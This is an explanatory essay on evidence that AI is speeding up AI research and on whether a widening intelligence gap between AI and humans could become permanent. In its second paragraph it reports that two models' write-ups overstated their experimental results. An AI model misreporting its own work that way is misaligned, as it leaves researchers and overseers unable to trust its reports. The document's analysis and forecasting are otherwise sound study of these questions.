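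*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power. The efficiency of the best models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a roughly tenfold rise in ten months.

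In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) set a task closer to invention, asking models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent.

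In the test Salvaggio cites, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The questions' original authors rejected the agents' results on both.

METR's own tests show a similar split. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results for public models, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

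TasteVal is consistent with the other tests, even though choosing experiments also takes judgement, because the researchers had already chosen the problem and each experiment gave the model quick feedback. The agents in the other tests did worst when they had to come up with an idea or decide whether finished research was good. Those decisions take up little of the working day in an AI company, but a mistake in one can waste all the work that follows.

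### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Suppose AI makes coding eight times as fast, and coding used to take up half of a researcher's time. The other half takes as long as before, so the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. Better algorithms are also only one source of more capable models, along with larger training runs.

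Cotra (2026) reasoned in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, from METR's twofold estimate back to the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, progress in algorithms has to more than double for overall progress to double. It would have to triple if algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.
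2. Progress in algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that range, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to sustain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, the necessary speed-up in labour may be about tenfold.

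A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. That is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people cannot divide a day's thinking perfectly.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, surprisingly close to this estimate. The agreement only weakly supports the estimate. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

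Under the same assumptions, an eightfold rise in code could correspond to very different rates of progress. If all of a researcher's work became eight times as fast, algorithms would improve 2.8 times as fast (the square root of eight), and overall progress would be about 1.9 times as fast. If only coding sped up, and it had previously taken half of the researcher's time, algorithms would improve about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress would be less than 1.2 times as fast. The rise in code is therefore consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic, but also with a change so small that an index like Google DeepMind's might not show it.

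### From r to five weeks

A doubling of the pace is not an explosion, even if AI causes all of the increase, because progress could settle at the faster rate or slow again as ideas get harder to find. To judge whether progress would keep accelerating, Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. They discuss four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time however many researchers there are.

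On diminishing returns, they rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill (2025), who estimated r, the returns to research effort, from historical data in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, and a fully automated loop would accelerate if r is above 1. The uncertainty is large, though. The 90% credible intervals, which each have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last is entirely above 1.

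Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress would speed up if the central estimates were right:

1. The averages for the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
2. With AI doing all the research, the percentage growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A therefore raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.31, and the next doubling takes only about 76% as long.
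3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times.
4. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and so on. Nine doublings take about 17 months.
5. Progress is then ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth takes about five weeks.

The result depends much more on the difference between λ and β than on r. The table repeats the calculation with two other sets of values, one of them Forethought's middle estimates.

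| Values | λ | β | r | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages from Ho and Whitfill | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| Same r, but λ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 12 | 23 months |
| Forethought's middle estimates | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 66 | 10 years |

In the last row, software would have to become about 10²⁰ times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and it would almost certainly reach some limit first. Raising r from 1.2 to 1.4 is enough here to turn hardly any acceleration within a few years into a fast explosion. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when a huge AI workforce takes over.

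The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but the speedup should be less than twofold because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. One likely cause is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make estimates of r too high. Some new algorithms, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in large training runs, so they might have achieved little if computing power had stayed fixed.

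Other errors could bias the estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each subfield. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, but a broader count would include people who contributed nothing. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools, and including them would raise r. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how much compute a trained model needs to run.

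### Compute, data, stubborn tasks and slow processes

The five-week figure assumes that none of the other frictions matters. The evidence on computing power is mixed. Researchers test new ideas in small experiments, then hope that the ideas work in a full-sized training run. If a useful experiment has to be, say, a hundredth of the size of the largest training run, experiments will need more computing power as those runs grow. The limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion would then be impossible. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full-sized runs in the same proportion. If researchers can instead learn enough from small experiments, computing power is much less of a constraint. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

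Data may be less of a problem in AI research than in other fields. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and coding, developers increasingly let models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed, which requires no new human text. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a training procedure and measure the effect. In biology, feedback comes from slow, expensive experiments, so a loop could produce excellent AI researchers long before excellent biologists.

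Chan and colleagues show only in theory that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome tasks that are hard to automate. They say that researchers lack data on which tasks will resist automation. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study and METR's useless AI-designed evaluations are early hints that, for at least a while after AI can carry out research, people will have to keep checking whether it is worth doing. But the tests cover only a few tasks, and TasteVal's results show how quickly performance can change once a skill can be scored.

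The slowest process is training a new leading model, which can take three months or more. This conflicts with the calculation above, in which the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. Developers could keep up that pace if they improved existing models without retraining them from scratch, or if more efficient methods made training much shorter. Otherwise, several doublings would have to arrive together in each new model, and progress would be slower than the calculation implies, as in Ord's loop with three-month steps. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much either workaround can help.

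### Naam's estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop is far too weak. He expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology, but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Someone can accept the model that gives an r of about 1.4 and still arrive at a loop this weak. The strength of the loop is a product of several uncertain numbers, so moderate disagreements about each of them multiply into a large difference. The following example starts from Ho and Whitfill's average and changes three assumptions. The numbers are illustrative and are not Naam's own.

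- **Computing power for experiments.** Chan and colleagues leave this out of their calculation. Forethought halves λ to account for it, which would reduce r from 1.39 to about 0.7.
- **The value of better AI.** The calculation assumes that doubling software quality doubles the amount of AI research labour. If quality has to quadruple before labour doubles, r halves again, to about 0.35.
- **Credit for past progress.** If half of the progress in the historical data came from growing computing power rather than from research, r halves once more, to about 0.17.

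To reach the threshold of 1, the loop would then have to be almost six times stronger, which is within Naam's range. He questions much the same assumptions, arguing that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in AI's test scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep progress going.

None of these halvings is inevitable. If AI finds ways to run experiments with less computation, computing power matters less. Better AI could also contribute more than the calculation assumes, because even a great many mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

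In September 2026, Naam saw no signs of acceleration. Six weeks later, METR found such signs at Anthropic, partly by including unreleased models. Google DeepMind's steady index supports Naam, and a version of METR's graph with a large one-off jump might too. Still, anyone who judges the loop only by released models will notice an acceleration late.

### What METR's finding changes

A faster pace at Anthropic is more relevant to some of the disputed numbers than to others. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought works out which by dividing the loop into three steps.

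In the first step of the loop, more capable AI provides more research labour. A moderate rise in capability seems to have increased useful labour a great deal, so Davidson now considers this step much stronger than before. This counts against the assumption that AI's quality must quadruple before its labour doubles.

The second is from more labour to more total research effort, which also includes computing power. Some economists had expected limited computing power to keep extra labour from making much difference. Davidson thinks METR's result rules this out, since progress roughly doubled even though computing power did not grow any faster than before. But computing power could still become a bottleneck once labour has grown much further, which Davidson had always found more plausible than an early bottleneck.

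In the third step, more effort leads to more capable AI. Part of the recent speed-up happened because progress became easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the success or failure of their own attempts. Davidson considers this step slightly stronger than before.

Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is somewhat more likely, but says it "could go either way". The finding has changed Davidson's view on timing more, because AI seems closer to automating AI research than expected. Davidson also expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates after that.

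This reasoning depends on METR's guess that AI causes most of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the grounds for that guess. If AI's share is smaller, the first two steps may be no stronger than people thought, and the third must be stronger. Improving AI would then be easier than the older estimates suggested, whoever does the research.

### What AI researchers expect

The people who build AI can weigh this evidence better than most outsiders, but they disagree too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so previously. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

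Most of them expected AI to become good at coding first, then to take over parts of research, and eventually to run whole research projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 expressed some technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. The tests of 2026 have largely supported that expectation.

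The clearest division was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would require conceptual breakthroughs. One researcher who had left a leading company described seeing argument after argument against further progress turn out to be false. A doctoral student said academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots.

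Neither group is neutral. Companies see their models before anyone else does, but they attract people who already believe in fast progress, and investors reward them for bold predictions. Academic culture rewards criticism, and academics have seen many earlier promises about AI fail. Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited, so the results show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. A single author developed the interview categories, and the AI model Claude sorted the answers used in some of the group comparisons.

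Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies and governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they are right, the disagreement may widen, because academics would be basing their arguments on older models than the ones companies use internally.

### Forecasts since November

METR's finding has shifted several forecasts. In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The group defines this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best human researchers in the world.

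Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected this to happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

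Other extrapolations give similar or slightly later dates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on automated work and found that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues extended the trend in METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every three months since 2024, and found that by mid-2028 AI would be able to complete research projects that last several months. Cotra writes in the subtitle of an essay that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

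These dates are less independent than they look, because most extend trends in data from a single company and several depend on the same partly redacted assessment. They also refer to different milestones. A forecast that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2027 could be right even if r is well below 1, in which case progress would speed up when AI took over the research and then slow down again.

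However, the forecasters' record gives no strong reason to dismiss them. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3, the top of the range.

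## What the intelligence gap would consist of

AI might overtake human researchers because it thinks faster than they do, because it runs in millions of copies, or because it has better ideas. Forecasts of when this will happen rarely separate these possibilities, but each would leave people behind in a different way. The intelligence gap is the difference between what AI and humans can do or understand, and it has four parts:

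- The speed gap is how much faster AI does the same thinking.
- The number gap is how many more minds AI can put to work.
- The quality gap is what AI can work out that people can't, even with plenty of time and many people.
- The comprehension gap is what AI has found that people fail to understand, including why it is right.

AI can be far ahead in one of these and level or behind in another.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's 2014 book, which correspond to speed, number and quality. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other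 animals can't.

The guide doesn't require a quality superintelligence to be faster than people or better at things they can already do. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, requires it to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. The guide's looser definition is more useful here because it keeps quality separate from speed.

The guide compares intelligence to baking. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. To extend the comparison, comprehension is whether anyone else can follow the recipe, so it depends on both minds involved. A discovery that only specialists understand may become clear to many more people once someone finds a good way to explain it.

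### A year in 32 seconds

Bostrom argued that an AI might think a million times as fast as a person. At that speed, it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that it could do more than a millennium of mental work in a day. A million days of human thinking is about 2,700 years.

Such a mind would see the outside world almost stand still. A person's ten-second answer would seem to take nearly four months. A signal travelling at the speed of light would take more than 18 subjective hours to reach the far side of the Earth. Bostrom suggested that a fast mind might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world. But it would still have to wait 19,000 subjective years for the result of a week-long laboratory experiment. The speed gap is therefore largest for pure thought and much smaller for work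 that depends on the physical world.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and guessed that it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would feel to it like more than 57,000 years.

The millionfold figure comes from comparing hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an online post, allows about a thousand cycles for each thought and estimates a millionfold speed-up for a mind running on brain-like electronics.

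Switching speed is a poor measure of thought, because the brain makes up for slow neurons by using a huge number of them at once. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁴ values, stored in the connections between neurons. If each connection handled 200 signals a second, the brain would do 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A processor that did one operation per cycle, with switches ten million times as fast as neurons, would still need ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to simulate one second of the brain's work. AI companies avoid this delay by running many processors in parallel, but nobody knows how many operations human thought requires.

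The time a system takes to finish a task is a more informative measure of its speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute. That is about 8 tokens a second, where a token is the word or part of a word that a language model handles in one step. By this count, a model that writes 100 tokens a second thinks about 12 times as fast as a person.

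However, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, that takes between 17 minutes and almost three hours. The model could therefore be more than three times as fast as the person, or take almost three times as long. In translation, by contrast, GPT-5 needed far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take. The speed gap differs from task to task, and for software tasks like these it was far below a factor of a million in 2025.

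### The fast-thinking dog

Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. With a millionfold speed-up, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. He used the term "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. Walsh used the example to object to the singularity, arguing that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, so faster chips alone won't make AI intelligent.

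Yampolskiy replied that a dog might learn to play decent chess if someone could train it for thousands of years, because its brain is a neural network much like ours. Brains can also be so adaptable that some people who are missing most of their brain have nearly normal abilities. He also said that the Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster.

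The processor example works because the 286 could already run a suitable program, though too slowly. Speed helps a mind that has a method for turning extra time into better answers. The dispute is over whether a dog has such a method for chess. Long training might give it one, but that would change the quality of the dog's mind as well as its speed. The medical cases show how adaptable human brains are, but they are little evidence about dogs.

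Walsh's argument therefore refutes the claim that speed alone produces quality, but it doesn't show that a speed gap would be unimportant. Everitt and colleagues note that the possibility of simulating a human brain in software weakens the argument, since engineers could then speed up a human mind instead of a dog's. People would find it hard to keep up with such a mind, as with Chalmers's sped-up Manhattan Project, even if an ordinary person could have had each of its ideas.

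Bostrom also thought that the three forms of superintelligence would be good at different tasks, but that each could eventually create the others, so all of them could do the same things in the long run. This may be true of minds that can already do research, but a fast dog could not design a better mind.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers' worth of work a single AI developer could run on its existing computers:

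1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day.
2. In a test of AI research skills, models wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This represents one researcher's working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers.

The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower than 20 million, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

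The estimate assumes that AI has reached the level of top human researchers and needs no more computation to run than today's systems. If an expert-level AI needed ten times as much computation for a day's work, the workforce would shrink to 2 million. The estimate also assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for running models on this workforce, though much of that capacity now serves customers.

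Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch AI, which had estimated 7 million "digital workers" a year earlier, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Those workers could do only tasks AI could already do. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate of the brain's computing power, and got only about 100,000 workers. The main uncertainty is how much computation replaces a day of human thought, not how many chips OpenAI has.

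The gap in numbers also depends on which people we count. Seven million digital workers far outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000. But the world's human workforce is hundreds of times larger than 7 million.

Speed and number are partly interchangeable. In principle, the computing power that runs 20 million researchers at human speed could run 200,000 at a hundred times that speed, though chips limit how fast any one copy can go. Speed is usually more valuable than number, as Cotra noted. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. Groups also lose time communicating. Their main advantage is variety, and a single fast mind could get some of that by trying several approaches in turn.

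### A million copies of an average researcher

Suppose that solving a problem takes one key idea, and that each average researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance of thinking of it. If a million researchers think independently, the chance that at least one of them has the idea is more than 99.99%. But a million identical copies that reason alike may do little better than one. If no average researcher could think of the idea, the chance stays at zero however many there are. A larger number of researchers can therefore make up for lower ability only if they think differently and some of them could think of the idea. Someone also has to recognise the right idea among the wrong ones.

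The history of science suggests that output grows much more slowly than the number of scientists. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total number of advances barely changed. The participant blamed poor organisation, arguing that scientists can't absorb most of what their colleagues publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries, and doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down.

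This is weak evidence, partly because people who compile such lists may pick a similar number of highlights from every generation, regardless of how much it discovered. But on either explanation, a million extra researchers would produce far less than a million times as many results. Copies of an AI might suffer less from poor organisation. Epoch AI points out that if millions of digital workers could learn on the job and share what they learned, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

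### Right answers with unreadable reasons

A hypothetical machine always correctly picks out the few compounds in a collection of thousands that will work as drugs, but its only explanation is a list of a billion numbers. Doctors could test and prescribe the drugs without anyone knowing why they work. The comprehension gap would be large, but the quality gap might be small, because chemists could have found the same drugs by testing every compound.

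There could also be a large quality gap with almost no comprehension gap, because following a solution is often much easier than finding one. For example, an AI might solve a problem that no person could have solved, then explain the solution in two pages that any student could follow.

People can also understand an AI's findings without understanding the AI, or the other way round. Everitt and colleagues warn that the behaviour of an AI at or above human level might be hard to understand even with a complete blueprint. Its makers could still follow a clear proof it wrote. Trust does not always require understanding either, since a computer can check a proof that no person understands.

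The volume of machine output can create a comprehension gap even if every sentence is readable. At Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. About 42 million people would have to read for eight hours a day to get through the 10¹³ tokens OpenAI's computers could generate daily. More readers or good summaries would narrow this kind of gap, but they might not help with an idea that was too hard to understand. Any measure of comprehension therefore has to specify who is trying to understand, how long they have and what help they get.

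### The gap in chess

Chess ratings quantify the gap between machines and the best human players. Magnus Carlsen led the human rankings in March 2026 with 2840 points, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). In May, CCRL (2026), which tests chess programs against one another, rated the program Stockfish 17.1 at 3792.

Taken at face value, the difference is 952 rating points. The Elo formula gives the weaker player's expected share of the game points as 1/(1 + 10^(952/400)), or about 0.4%. A draw is worth half a point, so if Carlsen never won, he could expect to draw about one game in 120.

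That figure is less exact than it looks, because the two ratings come from separate groups of players. CCRL calculated its ratings from almost two million games between programs. Elo predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs, but it would greatly change the comparison with Carlsen. The programs also had two minutes per game plus one second per move, while the human ratings are for classical chess, in which games can last for hours.

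CCRL also has a list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) gives Stockfish 18, a newer version, 4103 points on that list. Compared with Carlsen's rating, this implies that he would draw about one game in 720. Stockfish is clearly far ahead, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which list is used.

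Ratings also measure only results. A program can win by examining more positions each second or by judging each position better, and its rating combines these advantages in one number. The rating doesn't depend on how many of the program's moves grandmasters could explain afterwards.

### What a single number would leave out

AI systems are better than people at some AI research tasks and worse at others. Chan and colleagues report that AI has found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety, and that it sometimes predicts more accurately which research ideas will work. An automated research system also wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. But GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks, and METR found that none of the evaluations its AI systems designed were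 useful. More computing power doesn't always help. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that people could do many tasks that AI could not do with any amount of it.

An average can hide this unevenness. Suppose that a typical person scores 100 on each of ten tasks, and an AI scores 200 on five of them and 20 on the other five. The AI's ordinary average is 110, slightly above the person's, but its geometric average (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is only about 63, because low scores reduce a geometric average more. For a job that requires all ten tasks, the five low scores might matter more than either average.

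Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, cites a list of 71 definitions of intelligence and notes that researchers have never agreed on one. He describes a space of possible minds and distinguishes those that only make good choices in the moment from those that also learn throughout their lives. Most machine-learning systems do their learning before deployment, so they only approximate lifelong learning, a weakness that a short test could miss.

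A single number can still be useful. In a well-known definition, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is the kind of intelligence that matters for control. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with a much higher score will usually get its way.

A score for how well an agent achieves its goals doesn't measure whether anyone understands how it achieves them. It also doesn't show whether an AI's advantage comes from speed, number or quality, which matters for narrowing the gap. Slower hardware would reduce a speed gap, and fewer chips would reduce a number gap, but neither would help people understand an idea that was beyond every human mind.

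## The argument that humans may never close the gap

If some ideas are beyond every human mind, part of the intelligence gap will last forever. A more general argument says that people will never close the gap because AI will keep pulling away from them. It needs four premises:

1. AI keeps improving faster than humans do (the pace premise).
2. The human brain changes little on the relevant timescale (the fixed-brain premise).
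3. Help from AI doesn't raise human understanding enough to make up the difference (the help premise).
4. No ceiling stops AI at a level that humans can reach (the no-ceiling premise).

Good relied on the pace premise when he predicted that ultraintelligent machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Kurzweil combined this premise with the fixed-brain premise when he predicted that AI would redesign itself so quickly that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". He made an exception for people who merged with their technology. Stewart (2024), who quotes Kurzweil's prediction in *The human biological advantage over AI*, accepts that people may become unable to understand AI, but argues that this wouldn't make AI fit to lead because it has no nervous system to feel the consequences of its actions.

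Hutter defends the help premise. He argues that fast artificial minds could slow down and give people information as fast as they can absorb it, but that a biological brain has limited capacity even when linked directly to a computer. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that no human could fully understand some of an advanced AI's decisions, however it explained them. Two years earlier, he had defended the no-ceiling premise in his reply to Walsh. He granted that intelligence has physical limits but thought they might be too far away to matter in practice.

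Even if all four premises are true, "never" doesn't quite follow, because the fixed-brain premise covers only the relevant timescale, which might be a few decades.

### What "never" requires

If AI levels off at 1,000 times today's human level and people improve by 1% a year, people catch up in about 690 years (the n for which 1.01ⁿ = 1,000). At 10% a year, they catch up in about 72 years. How quickly AI reached its final level doesn't change these figures, as long as it got there first. But if human ability has a ceiling below that level, people never catch up.

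The table adds two cases in which AI never levels off. All levels are multiples of today's human level.

| AI | Humans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at 1,000 | Improve 1% a year | Catch up in about 690 years |
| Levels off at 1,000 | Improve 10% a year | Catch up in about 72 years |
| Levels off at 1,000 | Improve 1% a year up to a ceiling of 10 | Stop after about 230 years, a hundredfold behind |
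| Gains another 1,000 every year | Improve 1% a year | Catch up in about 1,400 years |
| Starts level with humans and improves 10% a year | Improve 5% a year | Never catch up, and the gap keeps widening |

Endless progress in AI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a permanent gap. In the third case, AI stops improving, but the gap remains because people stop improving sooner. In the fourth case, AI improves forever, but people eventually overtake it because they improve by a fixed percentage each time while AI improves by a fixed amount.

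The last case shows that a gap can stay open forever without putting any idea permanently out of human reach. AI reaches 117 times today's human level after 50 years, and people reach that level after about 98 years. If understanding depends only on level, people eventually understand each idea that AI understands, but the delay keeps growing.

All of these figures assume that intelligence can be measured on a ratio scale, as weight can, so that "twice as intelligent" has a definite meaning. IQ isn't a ratio scale, because its scores describe how people compare with one another. Someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

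The choice of scale changes catch-up times, just as it changes growth curves. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence runs from zero to one, and Hutter points out that the formula 1/(1 − I) turns a bounded score I into one that can grow without limit. Suppose, for illustration, that people score 0.5 on a bounded scale and AI scores 0.999. People improving at 1% a year would catch up in about 70 years. On the converted scale, people score 2 and AI scores 1,000, so at 1% a year they would need about 625 years. Both scales always give the same ranking, but a 1% improvement means something different on each, and nobody knows which scale, if either, describes how people improve.

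### Never, or not in time to matter

If people took 690 years to catch up, they would close the gap, but they would have been unable to follow events for more than twenty generations. Even 72 years could be too long. If an AI redesigned a country's financial system in 2040 and people didn't understand the design until 2112, historians could explain the choice, but the understanding would have come too late for anyone to use it to object.

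A permanent gap could also be harmless in some areas. Most people will never understand the mathematics behind the encryption that protects their bank accounts, but this does them little harm as long as someone they trust does. The gap matters most where people have to judge a decision before it takes effect and can rely only on the AI that proposed it.

### How low a ceiling would have to be

A child can learn the perfect strategy for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and then play as well as any superintelligence could, so the gap between them closes permanently in this game. Hutter uses the game to show what a ceiling on intelligence would look like. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by checking every line of play would take far more computation than anyone can perform, so in practice there is always room for a better player.

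If intelligence had a limit only slightly above the human level, the most advanced minds would differ from human minds mainly in speed and in how much information they had. People could record what such minds did, play it back slowly and follow it. Hutter doubts that humans are so near the limit, though he says he can't rule it out.

Physical limits on computing are one of several possible ceilings on AI, but they don't seem to be near the human level. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts. By Takahashi's figures for the minimum energy per calculation, an ideal digital computer could do as many on about a hundredth of a watt, so physics allows at least a thousand times the brain's efficiency. Ability needn't increase in proportion, because on many hard problems the benefit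 grows only with the logarithm of computing power.

Evidence might be a tighter limit. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that Archimedes, whose ability seems comparable to Einstein's, didn't discover relativity because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics, instruments and observations, which no amount of pure reasoning could replace. Like Kelly's example of physicists without a particle collider, this limits the pace of discovery more than how far AI can eventually go, since AI can run experiments too.

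Physics students today understand relativity with brains no better than Archimedes's, which also weakens the case for a permanent gap. Better concepts and teaching can greatly increase what the same brain understands. The fixed-brain premise therefore supports a permanent gap only if the brain also limits how much concepts and teaching can help.

### The limits of the brain

*Evolution of the human brain*, a scientific review, concludes that the brain's structure and the time its signals take both restrict what it can process, although its roughly 100 billion neurons and more than 100,000 kilometres of connections have led people to think its abilities are almost unlimited. Takahashi attributes the brain's response time of about a tenth of a second to its size and the speed of its nerve signals. Without enhancement, neither the brain's size nor its signal speed will change noticeably within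 a few generations.

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated the brain's limits in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 10 bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 possibilities.

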